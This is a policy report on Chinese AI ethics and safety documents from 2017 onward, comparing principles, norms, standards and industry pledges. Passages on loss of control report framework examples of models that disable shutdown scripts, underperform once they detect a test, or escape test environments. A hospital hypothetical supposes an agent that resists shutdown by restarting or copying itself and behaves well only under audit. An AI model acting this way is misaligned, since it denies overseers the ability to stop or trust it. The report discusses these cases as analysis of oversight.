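# How Chinese AI ethics bodies have framed frontier safety since 2017

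## The bodies that write Chinese AI ethics documents, and their vocabulary

Since 2017, Chinese ministries, expert committees, standards bodies, laboratories and companies have published many documents on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). A few are binding law, but many are principles or guidance that carry no penalty. The first, the State Council's plan of July 2017, deals mainly with industrial growth, jobs and privacy. Later documents also cover frontier safety, which means work on the severe risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main risks are misuse of a model for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot easily stop or reverse.

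In May 2026, a summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping led to plans for an official US–China dialogue on AI. This made it a practical question how far these texts commit anyone.

### Who issues what

China's government and Communist Party have parallel hierarchies. The ministries report to the State Council, which is the cabinet, and also to Party commissions. Matt Sheehan's overview of the system after the summit, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, places the real power on the Party side. The State Council issues the large development plans, such as the 2017 plan and the 2025 "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy. Bodies one level below it issue almost all the regulations.

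The Chinese government's work on AI ethics began at the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which Sheehan thinks was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan. In 2019, MOST set up a national committee on the governance of new-generation AI and released a set of principles (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*). Xue Lan, a scholar at Tsinghua University, chairs this expert committee. In 2023, MOST became the office of a revived Party commission on science and technology, and it has since been less involved in domestic regulation.

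Most of the binding AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI services. Accounts differ on whom it answers to. Sheehan describes it as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. China Media Project, a research group, puts CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department. The accounts probably differ because one official holds posts in all three bodies. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), Zhuang Rongwen heads CAC, directs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. On either account, CAC's primary business is online content.

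Technical standards for AI safety come largely from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China but works under CAC's guidance. Its best-known text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. The bodies that helped draft that version included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua. TC260's working group on AI safety has a wider membership. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs comes from an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

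The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) covers industrial uses of AI and now also has a large role in AI ethics. In December 2017 it issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry, which Triolo and Kania translated into English in *Translation*. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics review of research, but MIIT took the lead when the rule became final. In August 2026 an MIIT vice minister, Xin Guobin, announced that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were organising ethics reviews (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). MIIT also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that publishes research on AI risk. CAICT also assesses companies' models, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes.

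The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is responsible for coordinating these agencies. The leadership gave it that job after the release of ChatGPT but never announced the decision, and Sheehan is unsure how well the arrangement works. Sheehan also heard that the NDRC oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several members test models, but the network itself does not.

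Laboratories and industry alliances also write documents. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in 2025. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that alliances collect case studies, pass on incident reports, and draft group standards that can later become industry or national ones.

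Asia Society points out that no single body in this system both specialises in evaluating frontier risk and has authority across the fields that frontier AI touches. A Chinese document on AI is therefore primarily evidence of what its issuer thinks. It is often hard to tell from outside whether the rest of the government agrees.

### How much force a document has

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. China instead has a set of texts that differ widely in legal force. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, sorts them into laws, administrative measures and standards. Other texts rank below these and are not binding.

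| Step | Example | Issuer | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2025 amendment) | National People's Congress Standing Committee | Binding, but general: the state must support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision |
| Departmental rule | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | CAC with other agencies | Binding on companies that offer such services to the Chinese public |
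| Standard | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Standardization Administration of China | Binding, because it is a mandatory (GB) standard |
| Non-binding framework | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | TC260 | Guidance, and a source for later standards |
| Principles | Governance principles for new-generation AI (2019) | Expert committee under MOST | No sanction |
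| Pledge | AI safety commitments (December 2024) | 17 companies | A voluntary promise by the signatories |

Standards are the step that most misleads outsiders. Some are mandatory, while others, marked GB/T, are recommended. GB/T standards are not legally enforceable, but regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with a binding rule, so ignoring these standards is risky.

The 2017 plan falls outside this scale. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2017) classes it as government policy, valid nationwide. The plan sets tasks for ministries and affects companies through the funding and rules that follow.

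Non-binding documents have tended to cover frontier risks more fully than binding rules have. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of the binding AI rules so far. The fullest treatment of frontier risks is in TC260's framework, which is not binding. The ethics review measures in force since March 2026 are a partial exception, since under them highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may need review by outside experts.

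### Safety, control and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection against an enemy). The bilingual cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates it as "Safety" in the title and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Jeffrey Ding avoids choosing between the two in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* by printing both words with a slash. The English version of the companies' 2024 pledge also uses both words, in the phrase "AI safety and security".

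In Chinese official usage, *anquan* (safety or security) includes the security of the political system. China Media Project examined a generative AI standard that CAC released in 2025, which requires developers to test models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had helped to draft the standard. China Media Project concludes that when Western readers see a pledge on *anquan* and think of rogue AI, the convergence they see is partly imagined.

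That warning is fair for the binding rules, and Sheehan agrees that CAC spent most of the past five years on what it calls content security. But Sheehan finds that over the last two years or so, CAC and its subordinate bodies have turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools). The word *anquan* now covers these concerns as well as the older ones. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) placed his appeal in the context of global competition in technology. Readers therefore have to check which risks each document lists, because the word *anquan* in the title tells them very little about what the document covers.

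"Controllable", *kekong* (可控), is just as elastic. Three uses matter here:

- **Control by operators.** People who run a system can direct it, interrupt it and switch it off. In version 3.0 of its framework TC260 describes models that disable their own shutdown scripts, and treats this as a new challenge to AI's "operational controllability" (操作可控性).
- **Oversight by the state.** The authorities can keep the technology's development within limits they accept. The 2017 plan has this sense where it deals with supervision and calls for AI to stay within the sphere of the "secure and controllable", in the English of Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*.
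- **Independence from foreign suppliers.** No other country can cut China off. The usual policy phrase is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "self-reliant and controllable". TC260 raises the same worry as a safety risk of its own, the "risk of supply cut-off" (断供风险) for chips, software, tools and services, and attributes it to export controls by "certain countries".

A model can be controllable in one sense but not another. One trained entirely on Chinese chips and registered with CAC would be controllable in the last two senses even if its developers had no reliable way to stop it. It is often unclear from the text which sense is meant. In one sentence of the 2017 plan, the State Council wants China to occupy the "technological commanding heights" and wants applications to be "secure and controllable", which could be read in any of the three senses.

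In version 3.0, loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is mostly the opposite of the first sense. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The framework gives examples of models that refused to shut down, performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems.

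But officials also use "loss of control" for other things. In the same document, it covers a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse or a drone swarm. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that governments lose control of dangerous knowledge. Counting how often the phrase occurs would therefore overstate official concern about AI that resists its operators. A document can also mention that risk without treating it as a priority. According to AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it medium to low because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

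### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. The plan is mainly an industrial strategy. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by then.

The formula that later documents repeat appears early, in a State Council passage on the uncertainties of AI. The State Council lists changes in employment, pressure on legal and social theory, violations of privacy and challenges to international relations, and concludes that government should minimise risk and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". All of these dangers are effects of AI on society. In September 2026 央广网 still gave "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) as the direction in which China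 wants to steer AI, in a report on a framework that covers a danger not on the State Council's list, models escaping from tests.

The plan also set a timetable for ethics, tied to the industrial one. By 2020, China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025, it was to have an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security. The system was to be more comprehensive by 2030. The government kept roughly to this schedule. The expert committee's principles came out in 2019, and CAC had binding rules in force for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. China has no general AI law, though the plan never promised one.

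The measures are mostly about accountability. The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots. Supervision would have two tiers, one to hold designers accountable and one to monitor applications. An early-warning mechanism for AI security and solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios come closer to later frontier safety work, but the plan gives no detail on either. An office inside MOST was to carry out the plan, which helps explain why the first ethics documents came from that ministry.

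One sentence on international work sounds more futuristic. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, China will study "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision" and deepen cooperation on laws and rules. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua* (异化), is the Marxist term for estrangement, and it can also mean that a thing turns into something foreign to its purpose. The phrase may be an early reference to loss of control, but the State Council does not define it, and it calls these problems "common", meaning shared between countries, without calling them long-term. The plan does discuss the long term in its part on supervision, but the concern there is AI's effect on social ethics. It is hard to tell from the sentence what the drafters feared, though it is good evidence that China wanted a part in international rule-making on AI safety from the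 start.

The plan does not discuss superintelligence, an AI system escaping its operators, AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, or a level of risk at which a developer should stop. The technology of the time partly explains this, since the achievements the State Council lists are in speech and image recognition, industrial robots and driverless vehicles. But the plan's research goals include a hybrid of human and machine intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and it attaches no safety measure to this goal. It also sets no limit on military AI, although one of its aims is for AI to support command, decision-making and defence equipment.

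## The expert committee's principles of 2019 and norms of 2021

The State Council wanted China's first ethical norms for AI by 2020, and a small group of scholars and company researchers wrote them. In November 2017, MOST launched the plan and announced two new bodies. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* (Murphy) describes a promotion office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and an advisory committee of 27 people for research plans and projects. In early 2019 the promotion office added a committee on governance. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu 2019) dates it to February, and *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (Laskai and Webster 2019) to March. The promotion office held a work conference on February 15, which may explain the earlier date.

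Xue Lan, who also sat on the advisory committee, chaired the expert committee. The other members were Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii. Xue described their job as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. The official note introducing *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), by the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, also lists research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. Neither account mentions any power to make rules.

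The committee's main task for 2019 was to draft a set of principles. It collected suggestions online, and the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

### The eight principles

The committee published its Governance Principles on June 17, 2019, with the subtitle "Develop Responsible AI". The eight principles, each a short paragraph, are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Most deal with social harms such as bias, theft of personal data and monopoly, but three matter for frontier safety.

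Under the principle on safety and controllability, AI systems should keep improving their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve auditability, supervisability, traceability, and trustworthiness", in the translation by Laskai and Webster. They should also be robust and resist interference. The committee wants China to develop the ability to assess AI safety and to "manage" it. The English version that China Daily published under the committee's name, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses "control" instead. The Chinese word, *guankong* (管控), covers both.

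The committee does not define controllability. It lists it as a technical quality that systems have to varying degrees, like reliability, so the term probably means control by operators. But "supervisable" could also include state oversight.

The word "gradually" had a technical reason. Wu, Huang Tiejun and a third co-author surveyed the tools that developers would need to put such principles into practice, including tests, mathematical verification, and methods for interpreting the inner workings of neural networks. They concluded that these techniques were not yet mature enough for widespread commercial use. Proving even simple properties of a neural network is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. Their discussion of safety is mainly about threats from outside the system, in which an attacker slightly alters an input to fool a fragile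 network, for example so that a self-driving car ignores pedestrians.

On open collaboration, the committee encourages exchanges across disciplines, regions and borders. It wants international dialogue to lead to a broad consensus on a governance framework, standards and norms, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices for AI governance". A government could therefore take part without changing its own rules. The committee does not suggest any joint action on dangerous systems, such as countries warning each other of incidents. Zeng Yi went a little further at the launch, calling for "a global collaborative mechanism to govern AI issues". According to *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), the shared concerns Zeng had in mind were deepfakes and AI's impact on society in general.

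"Agile governance" means making rules quickly and revising them as the technology changes. Xue explained the idea in Washington in 2026, in remarks that Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue said governments should act early even if their rules have gaps, work with companies instead of playing cat and mouse with them, and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

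This principle ends with a call to "continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", the closest the committee came to frontier safety in 2019. The Chinese phrase 未来更高级人工智能 literally means "more advanced AI of the future", so the sentence is about systems that did not yet exist. This goes further than the State Council's 2017 list of risks, which covered only effects of AI on society. But the committee named none of these future risks, and at least one member, Li Renhan, was relaxed about them. He told China Daily when the principles were published that "AI is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think."

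The Principles have obvious gaps as a safety instrument. They set no threshold of capability or risk at which a developer must act. They also assign very few duties. The grammatical subject of the safety principle is "AI systems", so nobody in particular has to make a system controllable. No agency checks compliance, and there is no penalty for ignoring the Principles. If Xue's later account of agile governance reflects what the committee thought in 2019, the lack of penalties was at least partly deliberate.

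### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On September 25, 2021, the committee released the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which were closer to a code of conduct than its 2019 principles. It presented them at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. In an interview on Schwarzman College's *薛澜* page, Xue argued that if people ignore the small problems of a new technology, these can build up until society turns against it and it can't develop further. He wanted the Norms to give companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide.

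The Norms have 25 articles, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. "Management" includes making policy and allocating resources, so the Norms address officials as well as companies. Article 7 prohibits officials from misusing their power to infringe people's rights.

The fourth basic requirement is to "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". Humans should have full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and the right at any time to withdraw from an interaction with AI or to stop an AI system's operation. Translations differ on the right to stop a system. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "terminate". *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021),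 from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, uses "suspend".

The Chinese text in the committee's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024) supports "suspend". It uses *zhongzhi* (中止), to break off or suspend, rather than its homophone 终止, to end for good. The AGORA translation has its own error, putting AI "always under meaningful human control" where the Chinese has only "human control". "Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, where people use it to ask for more than a nominal human role.

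The table compares the two documents on the points that bear on safety.

| Subject | Principles, 2019 | Norms, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualities to improve | Transparency, explainability, reliability, controllability | The same, plus understandability |
| Qualities to reach gradually | Auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy | The same, plus verifiable and predictable |
| Withstanding disturbance | Robustness, resistance to interference | Resilience, adaptability, resistance to interference |
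| Human power over a running system | Nothing specific | Rights to refuse, withdraw and suspend; AI always under human control |
| Warnings and emergencies | Ability to assess and control AI safety | Risk monitoring, early warning, emergency plans, help for those who need to intervene |
| Cooperation abroad | A principle of its own, aimed at an "international" framework | Part of Article 9, which drops the word "international" from the same phrase |
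| Future AI | Research on the risks of more advanced AI | Study of potential risks in AI development, with no mention of more advanced AI |

The committee thus became much more specific about control over systems already in use, and less specific about future systems and international work. It also added a warning against underestimating or exaggerating ethical risks. The change of emphasis may reflect the public concerns that the committee took into account. The official note on the Norms lists these as privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, which are all problems with existing products.

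Some of the language is firmer than in 2019. Suppliers "must not" sell products that fall short of quality standards, and developers are not to carry out AI research that violates ethics. But CSET points out that the committee did not specify how anyone would enforce the Norms or mention any punishment. AGORA classes the Norms as proposed, not enacted, although under Article 25 they took effect on publication. Both descriptions make some sense, since the Norms are in effect as guidance but are not law.

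### What "controllable" requires in a hospital

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to rank patients by urgency, and a nurse notices that it keeps ranking people with chest pain too low. Under the Norms, people should be able to suspend the system immediately. For that right to be useful, the hospital needs a way to sort patients by hand, staff who still know how to do it, and a rule about who can order the suspension.

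The Norms cover part of this. Under Article 22, users should learn the skills needed for operation, maintenance and emergencies. Under Article 17, suppliers should monitor their systems, respond to feedback and be ready to help others intervene. Article 16 requires suppliers to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to give them an easy way to opt out.

The Norms are less clear about who holds the right to suspend. The committee gives it to "humans" (人类) in general, and the Norms set no priority among a patient who objects to the ranking, a nurse who wants to suspend it, and a manager who wants to keep it running because it shortens the queue.

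For a typical system of 2021, these are mostly organisational problems. A program that only produces scores will stop when someone turns it off, so "controllable" means that the off switch works, someone has the authority to use it, and the hospital can carry on without the system.

Suppose the hospital replaces it with an AI agent that also assigns beds and sends instructions to staff, and that the developers trained it to keep waiting times short. Being switched off would interfere with that goal, so if the agent has access to the software that schedules its own work, it might restart itself or hand its tasks to a copy. The nurse still has a right to suspend it, but the Norms apply to people and organisations, and this right does not ensure that the agent will stop. Staff would need tests showing that the agent cannot prevent its own shutdown even when it has a reason and an opportunity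 to try. No article asks for such tests. The committee requires that AI always be under human control but gives no method for checking this.

Hidden behaviour is a harder problem, because staff will suspend a system only if they see something wrong. If the agent ranked patients correctly whenever it detected an audit and carelessly the rest of the time, nobody would have a reason to use the switch. The Norms call for monitoring and for auditable, predictable systems. These requirements should catch many ordinary faults, but an audit is good evidence only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is auditing it.

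In 2021 both problems were largely theoretical. By 2026, TC260's framework included examples of both. Draft ethics review measures also provided for a second, expert review of highly autonomous decision systems where people's health is at risk, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. This review would probably cover the hospital's agent, but might not cover the simpler ranking program.

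### The committee's later history

The committee still exists, at least in name. *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), published in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, lists chair of the committee among Xue's current posts. But the committee's parent ministry now matters less in domestic regulation, and several members have gained influence elsewhere.

Xue, Zhou Bowen and Zeng Yi are among the leaders featured on CnAISDA's website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Xue also spoke at CnAISDA's launch in Paris, one of the few public hints about who leads it, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. Zhou, formerly of JD.com, now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Zeng's posts include places on the UN advisory body on AI and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health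 Organization, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. He is also president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance.

Some of these people now talk about frontier risks far more directly than the committee did in either document. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng joined a panel on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the US Capitol. Xue proposed that the United States and China work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, which is much more concrete than the 2019 principle on collaboration. In July he told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that loss of control was the most concerning kind of AI risk and that "humanity must retain ultimate control". In the same interview, translated in Pekingnology's *Let’s Talk It Through* (2026), he described a cycle in which AI improves itself without human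 engineers, and called it a stage that people must avoid.

Officials from the same circle have made similar statements. Li Meng, a former vice minister at MOST, argued on a panel with Xue in March 2026 that AI must never become able to escape human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理* (2026).

Zeng is more doubtful that external control will be enough. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), he argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's judgments, will probably not work for superintelligence. He thinks such a system would be safer if it developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than if it relied only on rules instilled by people. This is hard to reconcile with the Norms, where control depends mainly on people's ability to refuse or stop a system.

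### Influence on companies and later texts

The title of *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report from the German China research institute MERICS, expresses a common doubt about Chinese AI ethics. The committee's documents set no penalty for companies that ignored them. Xue claimed in 2020 that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the Principles, but *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020), which reported his remarks, names none of the companies. In the same interview, he urged companies to collect less user data and protect it better. The 2019 document already included a separate principle on privacy, so a year of voluntary guidance had evidently left a lot undone.

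By July 2026 Xue was arguing that fairness, transparency and similar values should stop being mere slogans and become technical rules that people can measure and enforce. In I-AIIG's transcript of the Washington panel, he describes the governance principles as a first layer, followed by data and security laws and then specific AI regulations. But one of the laws he named, the Cybersecurity Law, predates the Principles. Even when a law came later, the order alone does not show that the Principles influenced it.

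The wording of later documents is better evidence. In October 2023 China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals to other governments. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, makes the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI development, and makes the security of society and respect for human rights and interests its precondition. The first of the 2019 principles uses the same Chinese characters for both phrases. The text's phrase for a governance framework, standards and norms "with broad consensus" (具有广泛共识的人工智能治理框架和标准规范) matches Article 9 of the Norms exactly.

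China's position paper on AI ethics also has close parallels with the Norms. AGORA's English text, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance*, calls on governments to "require" developers to ensure that AI is "always under the control of humans" and gradually make it "verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy". That list is nearly the same as the one in Article 12 of the Norms, though the committee had only urged developers to do these things.

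Long matching passages are harder to explain by a shared official vocabulary than a short phrase like "safe and controllable", which the State Council was already using in 2017. The foreign ministry's drafters probably worked from the committee's documents, or from a source that both had used. So the committee probably influenced how China presents its position on AI to other countries, including the language of human control.

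The evidence for influence on binding domestic rules is weaker. Under the 2026 ethics review guideline, reviewers are to consider human well-being, fairness and system reliability, according to CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence*. Well-being and fairness are also the first two basic requirements of the Norms. But Wu and colleagues describe a survey of more than 20 sets of AI principles from around the world in which fairness and reliability were among the most common themes, so the drafters could have taken them from many other sources.

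## The Beijing AI Principles and the industry pledges

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by MOST, released the Beijing AI Principles on May 25, 2019, the month before the expert committee published its own principles. Zeng Yi, a member of the committee, led the drafting of the Beijing principles, which name forms of advanced AI that the committee's principles don't mention. Companies have since made their own pledges through an alliance close to MIIT. Their December 2024 pledge closely resembles one that a group of mostly Western developers made in Seoul that May.

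### An early mention of superintelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) had as partners Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The English text of BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists the league as an endorser but none of its member companies, so it is unclear what Baidu or Tencent individually agreed to.

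Seven of the 15 principles are about research and development, three are about use and five are about governance. Under "Control Risks", AI systems should become more mature, robust, reliable and controllable, to protect data, the systems themselves and their surroundings. This principle is close to the committee's principle on safety and controllability, and equally vague about who must act. But a separate principle does name researchers and developers, who should "take concrete actions" to reduce the risks of their products.

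The principle on cooperation calls for a global system of AI governance, partly "to avoid malicious AI race". BAAI does not explain the phrase, which could refer to a race between companies, countries or both. The committee also encouraged international cooperation but did not mention a race. A warning about one would have been awkward in a government text, since the State Council's 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

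The last principle, on long-term planning, calls for sustained study of the "risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. BAAI also wants "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

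The expert committee's Chinese text ends in nearly the same way, with a call for continuous research on future risks so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. But the committee refers only to "more advanced AI of the future", whereas BAAI names AGI and superintelligence. Because Zeng worked on both documents, the committee may well have started from his sentence and made it less specific.

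No public record explains the change, but the two groups had different jobs. The committee advised an office representing 15 ministries, and at least one committee member thought people exaggerated how uncontrollable AI was. BAAI could write more freely. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) notes that the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the text, though MOST very likely approved its publication. If so, MOST had no objection to the word "superintelligence" in a laboratory's document.

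BAAI also wanted foreign readers. It published in English, and Zeng told Xinhua that the principles showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". AGI was already a familiar subject abroad, and OpenAI had published a charter about it in 2018. Zeng's own views probably mattered too. He later told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, a US institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.

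TechNode praised BAAI for addressing superintelligence but criticised the lack of concrete steps. It also found the principles hard to take seriously while Chinese technology companies were helping to build mass surveillance. The long-term principle is undemanding, since a company could meet it by encouraging research by others.

### The draft Joint Pledge of 2019

Six days after BAAI's release, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published a draft Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline for comment. CAICT, the MIIT think tank, led the alliance's founding in 2017. By 2019 it had more than 250 regular members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among its 29 vice-chairs. DigiChina called the alliance "pseudo-official" and could not tell whether all the members would sign a final version.

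The draft has 18 articles. Article 5 deals with control more directly than either set of principles. Signatories would ensure that people can supervise a system and promptly take it over, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control", in DigiChina's translation. The drafters don't mention systems that resist a takeover, so they probably had faults in mind, such as those that require a driver to take the wheel from a self-driving system. Still, this is an early reference to loss of control in a Chinese industry document, and it comes with a practical requirement.

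The draft covers future risks in less detail than BAAI's text. Article 14 calls for more research on the "potential risks" of AI development but does not mention AGI. Article 11 is more unusual because it would have companies help write standards and make principles such as controllability measurable. The draft sets no deadline for this and requires no reports. It leaves supervision to "society" and interpretation to the alliance.

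### The AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and the Seoul commitments

On December 24, 2024, AIIA launched its AI Safety Commitments with 17 companies. The companies include the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, large technology companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, and two state telecoms groups. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

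Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below those thresholds (*AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly, 2024).

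| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, with internal and external red-teaming (simulated attacks and misuse) | Red-team models before release or update; for large models, give priority to reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, and a plan for what happens if a model crosses them | "Realistic safety risk baselines" that each company sets, with no stated consequence for exceeding them |
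| Security | Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from outsiders and insiders | Encrypt operational data, guard against poisoned training data, run penetration tests and prepare for incidents; no mention of weights |
| Open-source models | No separate commitment | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on its use, except where this would add to the risk or reveal too much commercial information | Disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks; no framework required |
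| Frontier risks | The main subject, handled through the thresholds | Research on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied AI (robots and similar machines) |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources within the company | Appoint a leader for safety and a specialist team |

Singer concludes from the similar wording that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. The two are most alike on organisation, red-teaming and disclosure, and least alike on what a company must do after a bad test result. If testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a Seoul signatory should already have decided whether that risk is intolerable and, if so, should withhold the model until it has a fix. An AIIA signatory should have a process for reducing the risk and should warn the public, but it has not promised to delay the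 release. Its testers might also have missed the problem, since chemical weapons are not among the priority fields for testing in the AIIA commitments.

Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure, and it covers open-source models, which matter more in China because companies like DeepSeek publish their weights.

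In July 2025, CnAISDA released a revised version with CAICT in the lead. The Chinese text of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) describes baselines that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求), which gives companies even more room than the English "realistic". A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue and sharing experience in managing risks.

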